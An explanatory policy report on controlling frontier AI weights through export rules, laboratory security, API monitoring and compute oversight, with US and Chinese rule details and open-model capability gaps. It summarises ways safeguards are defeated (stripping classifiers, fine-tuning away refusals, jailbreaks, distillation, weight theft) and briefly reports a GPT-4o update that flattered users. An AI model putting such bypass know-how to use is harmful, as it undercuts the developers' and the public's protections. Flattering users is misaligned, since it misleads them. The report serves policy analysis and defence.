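# Laboratory security, API monitoring and compute oversight compared with controls on AI model weights

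## What is protected, from whom, and by which controls

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and they determine how it turns an input into an answer. For the largest models, their files run to terabytes. Anyone with those files and enough chips can run or modify the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2 or DeepSeek's R1. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer or with companies that host the model, and everyone else uses it as a service, often through an API (application programming interface), which receives customers' requests and returns the model's answers.

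Some of these models' capabilities would help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Governments and AI developers have four kinds of control for keeping such capabilities from people who would misuse them: they can restrict the release, export or use of the weights; secure the laboratories that hold the weights; monitor how customers use hosted models and cut off those who misuse them; or oversee compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run models. These controls act at different times and against different people, so one cannot simply replace another.

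### Holding the weights and using the model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, gave the standard account of why the weights deserve more protection than other parts of an AI system. Weights are expensive to produce. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone who wants to reproduce the weights needs their own chips, data and research methods. A thief needs only the compute for inference (running the finished model) and the model's architecture (the structure engineers fix before training). RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or part of one, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

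Running a large model is harder than the price per token suggests. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise, so misuse of those models is mostly limited to well-resourced actors. (Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, releases open models itself.) Small models need far fewer resources, and many image generators run on a phone.

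A company that hosts a model can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (smaller models that score requests or answers as harmful or harmless), checking accounts and monitoring use. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the classifiers, which Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Removing the refusals takes slightly more work because they are part of the weights. The holder has to fine-tune the model, training it further on a small set of new examples until it stops refusing. Developers have tried to build models that resist this, but a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international expert review, cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse such protections.

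A better defence may be to leave dangerous material out of the model's training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological hazards from the data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models protected after training. But the method is new, and Casper and colleagues also report a failed attempt at filtering on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

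Closed models have weak safeguards too. Users can get round refusals with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, or by misusing the fine-tuning services that some providers sell, but the provider has a chance of noticing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that, by default, the developer of an open-weight model cannot see how it is used, because it may be running on a personal computer, on rented cloud servers or on a platform that specialises in hosting open models. Only the specialised platforms reliably know which model they are running, and a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. Hospitals and banks value this privacy because they can use a model without sending patients' or clients' data to anyone.

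The last difference is that nobody can recall copied weights. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. Licence terms do little to control how copies are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

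Access to a model can range from use by the developer's staff only, through APIs, to full publication of weights, code and data. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, marks a break in this range where the public can download the weights. Before that point, the developer can still update a filter, close an account or shut the model down.

### Where each control acts

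Compute oversight can act before there are any weights to protect. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and large runs need so many that they are hard to do without AI chips. Meta used 3.3 million GPU-hours to train its Llama 2 models, which would cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A government can restrict who buys such chips, or require sellers to check who a customer is before selling computing capacity or access to a model, which is called customer identification or know-your-customer (KYC). Anyone who later obtains the weights also needs compute to run or fine-tune them, but much less.

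Laboratory security protects model weights from training onward, for as long as they are secret. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on the trained model, the company's own internal use, the public API, and installations on a customer's premises. The files are so large that an unauthorised transfer is easier to spot, but the need to serve customers around the clock limits how far a company can isolate the machines. RAND grades a laboratory's protection from SL1 to SL5 by the class of attacker it can withstand.

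Controls on weights apply when a developer is about to publish them or give them to someone else. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a study of open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists possible controls, including a ban on wide distribution, a licensing requirement for firms that receive weights, export controls, and staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step while watching for harm. Export controls require a company to get an export licence, which is government permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign country or person. All these controls must be applied before the weights are published. After publication, laboratory security can't protect the weights either, because it guards only the developer's own copy.

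API controls act last, on each account and each request. The provider can ask customers who they are, run classifiers over requests and answers, look for patterns of abuse across accounts, and withdraw a model that proves dangerous. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* says that a deployed model is also a prime target because hosting connects it to outside networks. The API therefore needs hardening against theft as well as monitoring for misuse.

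### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by "operational capacity" (OC). The resources in the table are those available to a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same definitions.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist hacker |
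| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money but with access | A criminal hacking group; a disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, and state resources such as legal cover | A foreign intelligence agency on an ordinary operation |
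| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few operations that a leading state ranks highest |

The classes describe operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only a handful. RAND put gangs and employees together in OC3 because robust defence against either takes about the same investment.

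The 32 experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study agreed much more closely on what attackers up to OC3 can do than on what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. This disagreement matters because the case for very strict security rests on the top two classes. The scale also measures only the ability to steal. A trained virologist who cannot hack would rank at the bottom but might still be the person a biosecurity official worries about most. Partly for this reason, Zhang proposes describing adversaries by six attributes, including prior knowledge of the relevant field.

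### Three routes to a capability

The easiest way to obtain a model's weights is to download them if they have been published. This takes no hacking, and an amateur gets the same file as an intelligence agency.

An attacker can also steal closed weights. RAND lists 38 methods, including exposed passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. A successful thief, like someone who downloads open weights, has a model that nobody else can monitor or withdraw.

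An attacker can also open an account with the company that hosts a closed model, under a false name if necessary. The provider can still act against attackers who only use the model through its service. But attackers can also copy the model by distillation, which means collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. They then hold the second model's weights themselves. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes both distillation and extraction, the attempt to reconstruct the original weights through the model's interface. RAND's experts said they were very uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks were in 2024.

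| Control | Downloading published weights | Stealing closed weights | Using or copying a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On weights | Decisive before publication, useless after | Adds a legal penalty; no physical barrier | Little, unless the rule also covers access to the service |
| Laboratory security | None | The main barrier | Little; limits on queries per account slow extraction |
| API monitoring | None, except through hosting platforms | None once the weights are gone | The main barrier |
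| Compute oversight | Can deny the chips for running or fine-tuning large models | The same | Can deny a copier the chips for training; no effect on mere use |

A country with enough chips, data and researchers can train its own model without using any of the three routes. Compute oversight is the control aimed most directly at preventing this. Laboratory security also matters here if it covers research methods as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat those methods as a separate target for theft. Methods are much harder to contain than weights because an engineer can reveal one in conversation.

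### Marginal risk

Keeping one model from an attacker achieves little if the attacker can get equal help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow. Researchers centred on Stanford and Princeton brought the idea into the debate on open models. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) called marginal risk the critical question in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, and two months later Kapoor and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing it.

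The procedure has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, establishes how much of that harm already happens without open models, and identifies what defences exist. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but cannot show by itself that open models raise the risk.

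They also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune an image generator on a particular person and the harm was already happening. They judged it low for the automated search for software flaws. This second judgement, made in February 2024, rested partly on their knowing of no attacker who had successfully used open models in this way, and on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. It is not a reliable guide to the models of 2026. Zhang notes that Anthropic has since held back a model, Mythos, from public release because of its cyber capabilities.

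How much a model's release adds depends on the baseline used for comparison. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft's safety framework considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Other developers compare their models with human performance. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss on practical biology questions before release, rival open models did about as well, so the release added little to what those models already offered. It might have added a good deal if the baseline had been only textbooks and search engines.

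A baseline that moves with the market has a worse defect. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass a test of marginal risk while the total risk keeps rising. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and finds that developers have no shared baseline that would reveal it. The objection seems right, but it applies more to the moving baseline than to the idea of measuring marginal risk, because a government still needs to know what a restriction would take away from an attacker.

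### Four questions for every control

Marginal risk limits how much a control can be worth. How much of that value the control delivers in a given case depends on four questions.

1. Which attackers does it stop? RAND's classes give the answer for theft. For the other routes, what counts is whether the attacker has money, chips, and a willingness to lie about who they are.
2. What evidence shows this? A laboratory that has never detected a theft may be secure, or it may have missed one. Many of the national-security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.
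3. What does it cost legitimate users? NTIA expected restrictions on weights to slow research, including research on safety, and to push investment and talent towards more permissive countries. If those countries publish comparable models, the restricting country pays the cost and keeps the risk.
4. Can anyone reverse a failure? A provider that spots misuse late can still close the account, whereas a developer whose weights have leaked has nothing left to close. As Tse and colleagues observe, a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. A mistaken restriction is easier to undo, although the people who went without the model in the meantime have already borne the cost.

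## Export licences for model weights: the US rule of 2025 and China's draft of 2026

The United States adopted an export licence requirement for model weights in January 2025 and abandoned it before enforcing it. China proposed one in October 2026. Neither requirement would recall weights that a developer has already published or cover ordinary use of a model through an API.

### NTIA's advice to wait

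In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open weights but not to restrict them yet. It said open models let people with little money take part in AI research, reduce the market power of a few large developers, and let users keep their data to themselves. It weighed these benefits against the risk of misuse that the developer could neither see nor stop.

NTIA found too little evidence on marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be warranted. It recommended that the government collect evidence of what open models can do, compare it with thresholds of concern, and consider restrictions if a model crossed one.

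That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but under the plan, officials who discover after a release that a model has crossed a threshold can restrict only the next model. Monitoring works if the government tests models before publication, or if capabilities grow slowly enough for one release to give warning of the next.

### Which weights needed a US licence

Six months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, decided that the most advanced closed models did need a licence. It explained why in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Like RAND, BIS singled out the weights because they are harder to reproduce than a model's architecture or code. It reasoned that sending an advanced model abroad, even to a careful company in an allied country, raised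 the risk that China or another restricted country would get it. American developers might still need to store models abroad to serve customers there, so BIS wanted to allow exports of weights, but only to sites with strict security.

The rule gave model weights their own entry, 4E091, on the US list of controlled items. The text of the rule survives in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. Together with law firms' summaries, it shows the questions a company had to answer before sending weights abroad:

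1. Has the developer published the weights? If so, the company needs no licence.
2. Did training take more than 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion? If not, it needs no licence.
3. Is some published model so capable that matching it would take more operations than this model's training took? If so, it needs no licence.
4. Do the recipient and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters in one of 19 listed places? These were the United States and 18 partners, among them the United Kingdom, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. If so, the company can use a standing exception, provided that the weights go to a secure facility outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo.
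5. If none of these applies, the company must apply for a licence, and BIS will presume that the answer is no.

The presumption of denial also covered many countries that are not adversaries of the US. Companies from India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, which were not on the list, faced the same presumption as Chinese companies. BIS was less strict about chips, and let most countries outside the list import a fixed quantity of computing power with a presumption of approval.

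The practical burden was probably smaller than this sounds. Developers of closed models seldom give their weights to anyone, and an American company could still run its model in its own secure data centre in, say, Brazil and sell access from there. Customers outside the 19 places who wanted to run a leading closed model on their own machines would have lost the most.

### Security conditions and foreign-made models

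To use the exception, a company had to store the weights under conditions taken largely from the US government's rules for sensitive data in the cloud. It had to keep them on machines that no other organisation used, vet its staff and run a programme against insider threats. The operator had to work out how much data each interface needed to send and limit transfers to that rate. If the weights could leak out at that rate within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow API. A one-terabyte file would take six months to leak at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

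These storage conditions made laboratory security part of an export rule, and they may have been the rule's most useful part. A licence requirement stops law-abiding companies from sending weights to the wrong place, but it does not stop spies, who do not apply for licences. The storage conditions at least make theft harder.

BIS also claimed authority over some foreign models. If a foreign developer trained, fine-tuned or compressed a model above the threshold in a data centre abroad that ran on chips subject to US export controls, the rule applied to the weights wherever they went next. If a customer from outside the 19 places wanted computing capacity to train a model this large, BIS told cloud companies to treat the request as a warning sign and ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

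In China, a threshold of 10^26 operations would apparently have covered no model released by 20 October 2026. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, cites estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Yet several of the released models are capable enough for governments to worry about. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS chose training compute because it judged this a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The proxy becomes less accurate as developers get better performance from each operation, and it misses much of the benefit of training on a stronger model's answers.

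### Why the rule left open models alone

Lawyers explained the exemption for open models in two ways. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) attributes it to their smaller computational size. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* attributes it to the fact that US export regulations do not apply to published technology. The legal reason is stronger because it does not depend on how large open models were in January 2025, and would still hold if a developer published a very large one.

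The exemption also set the limit for closed models. Write C for the number of operations used to train a closed model, and C_open for the number needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. The closed model needed a licence only if

C > max(10^26, C_open).

The threshold applied the idea of marginal risk to closed models. If a developer published a model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would rise to that figure, and every closed model below it could be exported without a licence.

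The US rule's baseline had a weakness: it moved with the strongest published model, whichever country that model came from. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have loosened the rule by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

Models built on open ones were mostly exempt too. According to ArentFox Schiff, such a model was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Removing a model's refusals takes far fewer operations than either figure.

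### Withdrawal before enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, under a new administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told enforcement officials not to apply it.

The announcement did not repeal the regulation, which stayed on the books for another eighteen months. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release was legally a rule. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) records that BIS formally rescinded the regulation on 19 November 2026, in a new rule on chips and remote computing. The four main changes it lists do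 not include a replacement control on weights.

Because BIS never enforced the licence, nobody can count refusals, diverted models or lost sales. Claims that it would have protected American models or crippled American companies are predictions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but that order concerned who could use hosted models.

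### China's three thresholds

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. In recent years officials had used the catalogue mostly for industries that China dominates, such as rare earths and battery materials. Of the proposed entries, 23 concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the revision by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six of these as prohibited and 17 as restricted. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies.

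One restricted entry covers the core technology of advanced models, including weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and inference more efficient. It applies to any model that meets at least one of three tests.

The first is 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in the American rule. No Chinese model is known to meet it.

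The second test is two trillion parameters, or individual weights. ChinaTalk finds four Chinese models of that size: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. This test matters most at present because Chinese developers are short of chips and often use mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the network works on each token. Engineers usually estimate that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of data. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, going by its name, 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. It would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, compared with 7 trillion if all its parameters were active. Such models can therefore exceed two trillion parameters while staying below 10^26 operations. But developers choose the number of parameters and could stop just short of two trillion.

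The third test is whether the model ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency, or even how often customers call the model, so a cheap, popular model could qualify on usage alone. The draft names no organisation to do the ranking, and existing leaderboards often disagree. Companies can't plan a release around this test unless the ministry tells them which list it will consult.

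Other entries are based on a model's training data or purpose. The ministries would prohibit the export of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and require a licence for those trained on "important data". Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this could apply even if the data never leaves China. A model trained on important data would not need a licence if that data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the model meets several safety conditions. The draft would also prohibit the export of certain AI tools that write malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, and restrict some tools that search for software flaws. These entries are more closely tied to the capabilities that worry security officials than any parameter count is.

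### What China's draft leaves out

The ministry excluded use of a restricted model through an API, an app or a subscription service from the licence requirement. Running the same model on infrastructure abroad counts as an export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A Chinese company could answer a customer in Jakarta from a server in China without a licence, but would need permission to put the weights on a foreign cloud company's servers. Akin adds that "automatic authorization" may be available where Chinese companies build and run their own computing centres abroad.

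The draft's treatment of open weights is less clear. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, which covers every model that people can download today. But the same list of cases for automatic authorisation includes "open-sourced technologies", which implies that a developer about to publish a restricted model for the first time would have to file something. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance on filing. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute replied that it was unclear what this would mean in practice. Automatic clearance would only give the ministry a register of releases, but if officials can delay or refuse it, developers will need a licence to publish, which the American rule expressly avoided.

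The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters of any of the 40 listed technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology to a foreign user, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The requirement also covers exports already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing a model's weights as an example of a covered export. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects may refer to open releases. ChinaTalk found no such interim requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and interprets this one as a way for the ministry to learn what companies export before it decides what to license.

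| | US rule, January 2025 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Never enforced; formally rescinded in November 2026 | Licence still proposed; registration in force |
| General test for models | More than 10^26 operations, and above the best published model | 10^26 operations, or two trillion parameters, or a top-ten ranking |
| First publication of weights | No licence | Probably a filing with promised clearance |
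| Use through an API | Outside the control | Outside the control |
| Hosting abroad | Allowed for companies from 19 places, with security conditions | Licence, possibly automatic for a company's own centres |
| Models made in other countries | Covered if trained abroad on US-controlled chips | The entry concerns exports of Chinese technology |

The two governments also had different aims. BIS worried mainly about what an adversary would do with a model. China shares that concern in its draft but also wants to protect trade secrets. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who say that the update is necessary to stop an outflow of core technology and that companies can still export restricted items lawfully. China also wants control over the sale of whole companies. After Meta agreed in December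 2025 to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, Chinese authorities used a security review to have the deal reversed. Under the draft, they could treat a similar sale as an export.

### After the consultation closed

The ministries took comments until 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal, so the licence requirement was not yet in force and the registration duty continued.

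Developers had begun to change their releases anyway. In mid-November Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had released the newest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

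The timing is weak evidence that the draft caused all this. Z.AI had carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement. Tencent's chief AI scientist gave a different reason, that models would soon be capable of real harm. A company with a leading model may also prefer to sell access to it rather than release the weights. The draft even gives developers a reason to publish sooner, since weights released before the new catalogue takes effect will already be in the public domain. Fear of a licence requirement could explain Alibaba's decision, but the other explanations fit about as well.

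### Proposals to keep Americans off Chinese models

Some American officials have also considered restricting the use of Chinese models in the United States. SiliconANGLE, citing Axios, reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which companies may not export controlled goods or technology without a licence. This would have effectively barred American companies from using the laboratories' models without permission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese laboratories that release open weights. Accusations that these laboratories had used APIs to copy American models added to the pressure for retaliation.

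The Entity List is an odd tool for this purpose because it mainly governs what people send to a listed company, while someone who downloads published weights receives something. A listing would probably work because large companies would drop the models to avoid legal trouble. It would have little effect on criminals or on individuals with a copy on a laptop.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry open letter dated 24 July, asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but Anthropic is not listed. The signatories argued that open weights let smaller organisations build on advanced models without training their own, preserve competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also asked policymakers to pursue unlawful copying through targeted legal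 measures, without treating all distillation as theft.

The letter never mentions Chinese models. Most of it defends developers' freedom to publish, but a government could allow that and still restrict Americans' use of models published by Chinese developers. Many signatories also have money at stake, since open models bring customers to companies that sell chips, cloud services and software. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but it means the number of signatories is little evidence for it.

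### Can publication wait until the risk is known?

The best reason to restrict model weights before release is that nobody can recall them afterwards, as even the signatories of the Microsoft letter accept. Attackers do use models whose weights have been released. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

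The signatories reply that defenders need models as capable as those of their attackers, and that open weights let many independent teams find and fix flaws. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. These claims are plausible, but the letter gives no measurements, and equal access doesn't guarantee an equal result. A hospital has to update all of its machines, because an attacker needs only one that is unpatched. Developers can also give defenders a head start without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did when it offered its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations for defensive work. But someone has to choose the organisations, and small ones are easily left out.

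The DeepSeek attacks are evidence of misuse but not of marginal risk, and justifying a delayed release would require evidence of both. Delay makes the most sense for a model that clearly surpasses every published model in a dangerous skill, and very little sense for one that only matches them.

### Rules that stop at the border

A country that restricts only its own developers does not limit what others release. In 2025 this was a strong objection to any American limit on open weights, because Chinese laboratories were publishing capable models that anyone could download. BIS in effect accepted the objection when it tied its threshold to the best published model from any country.

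China's draft weakens the objection somewhat, because if the main supplier of strong open models starts to hold back its best ones, there would be fewer foreign substitutes for the models an American rule restricts. But the two governments have no agreement. Beijing could approve every open release within a day, and developers in other countries could supply models instead. Mistral in France publishes weights, and Nvidia announced a coalition in March 2026 to build advanced open models with Mistral and others. Joint restraint would need at least a common test for dangerous models, and a top-ten ranking that counts popularity could hardly serve as one.

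A ban on American use of Chinese models has the same problem, but worse. Attackers could still download the weights from servers around the world, while law-abiding American companies, including security firms, could not use them. The ban would do almost nothing to keep a capability from hostile users, though there may be other reasons for it, such as fear of hidden flaws in the models or a wish to deprive Chinese laboratories of influence.

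### Licences and free speech

If weights count as speech, a US licence requirement for publishing them may be unconstitutional. Courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his source code, sued. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges agreed with him that the licence requirement was a prior restraint (a demand for official permission before speaking), but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

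Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. People write code for other people to read, while a training process produces weights, and no one can read an argument in them. A court might well regard them as closer to a machine part. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, and a licence requirement for publication would apply to them as well as to companies. Even if the First Amendment applies, the government could win by showing that the danger is serious enough and the rule narrow enough.

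The 2025 rule avoided most of this difficulty because it did not restrict publication. A company that sends secret weights to one foreign customer is not addressing the public. A ban on downloading Chinese models would be harder to defend, since Americans have some right to receive foreign speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Sanctions on a laboratory's business dealings would probably fare better in court than a ban on possessing its files.

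### Countries that depend on other countries' models

For a country without a leading developer, each of these controls lets a foreign government decide which models local companies may use. According to Shivam, Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek and Qwen can keep running the weights they have already downloaded, but their access to future models above China's thresholds is less certain. Colville warned that compliance duties could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and the global cloud companies that host their models. The American rule would have made leading closed weights almost impossible for the same businesses to obtain. BIS acknowledged that the world could not get the full benefit of advanced AI unless trustworthy organisations abroad had access to the models or the chips.

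Defenders of the controls can answer that API access continues under both the US rule and the Chinese draft. For many purposes this is enough, and a small company may prefer it to running a huge model itself. But the provider or its government can shut down a hosted service overnight, and a bank that may not send its clients' data abroad can't use a foreign one. Published weights can't be recalled, which worries security officials but makes the weights dependable for foreign users.

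Indian companies have some alternatives. Sarvam, an Indian developer, belongs to Nvidia's coalition, and only four known Chinese models exceed the two-trillion mark. If the best models that remain open are only slightly behind the closed ones, losing access to a few restricted models is a nuisance, but if the gap is large and growing, Indian companies will have to accept weaker models or rely on services that someone else can switch off.

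## Open-weight models: how far they trail closed ones and how long other controls hold

The gap between open and closed models also determines how long the other controls are useful, because those controls protect little once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Estimates of the gap used to vary widely. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Epoch AI that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

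### A government test of hacking skill

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with closed models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released earlier. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out.

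Part of the test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Of these, 18 need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years' experience in security, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

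AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The main range imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI usually averaged ten runs per model, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

| Open model | Narrow tasks | 32-step range |
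|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months earlier |

AISI concluded from these results that the best open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025.

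AISI puts less weight on the ranges than on the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell why a model gets stuck on one. For example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good score doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they are probably slightly better than their scores.

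The models' own safeguards hardly interfered with the testing. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when it involved figuring out how compiled software works, and the testers asked again.

AISI warns that these results don't support inferences about other capabilities. A biosecurity official, for example, can't assume that open models are four to seven months behind in biology, where the gap could be smaller or much larger.

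### Why Epoch AI's four months is a different measurement

In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months across AI capabilities in general. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap was the time between the two dates.

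This figure resembles AISI's but is counted from a later date. AISI counts from the release of the closed model that the open one has matched, while Edwards and Emberson count from the release of a closed model better than the open one. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 153.5, and the open model Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) scored 151.6. The gap is therefore about eight months by AISI's method, counting from GPT-5, and about five months by Edwards and Emberson's, counting from Gemini 3 Pro. AISI's method is better for judging how long safeguards last, because a developer needs safeguards from the day it releases a model.

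Edwards and Emberson also used a lenient test for catching up. They estimated the models' scores from many resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of them. If they had required a higher score outright, the average gap would have been six months.

The two organisations also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, while Epoch found that the general gap had grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. They could both be right, since open developers may have been catching up in hacking while falling further behind in other skills. The gap varies by skill. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

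Epoch gives two reasons why open models may trail closed ones by more than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so the index leaves those out.

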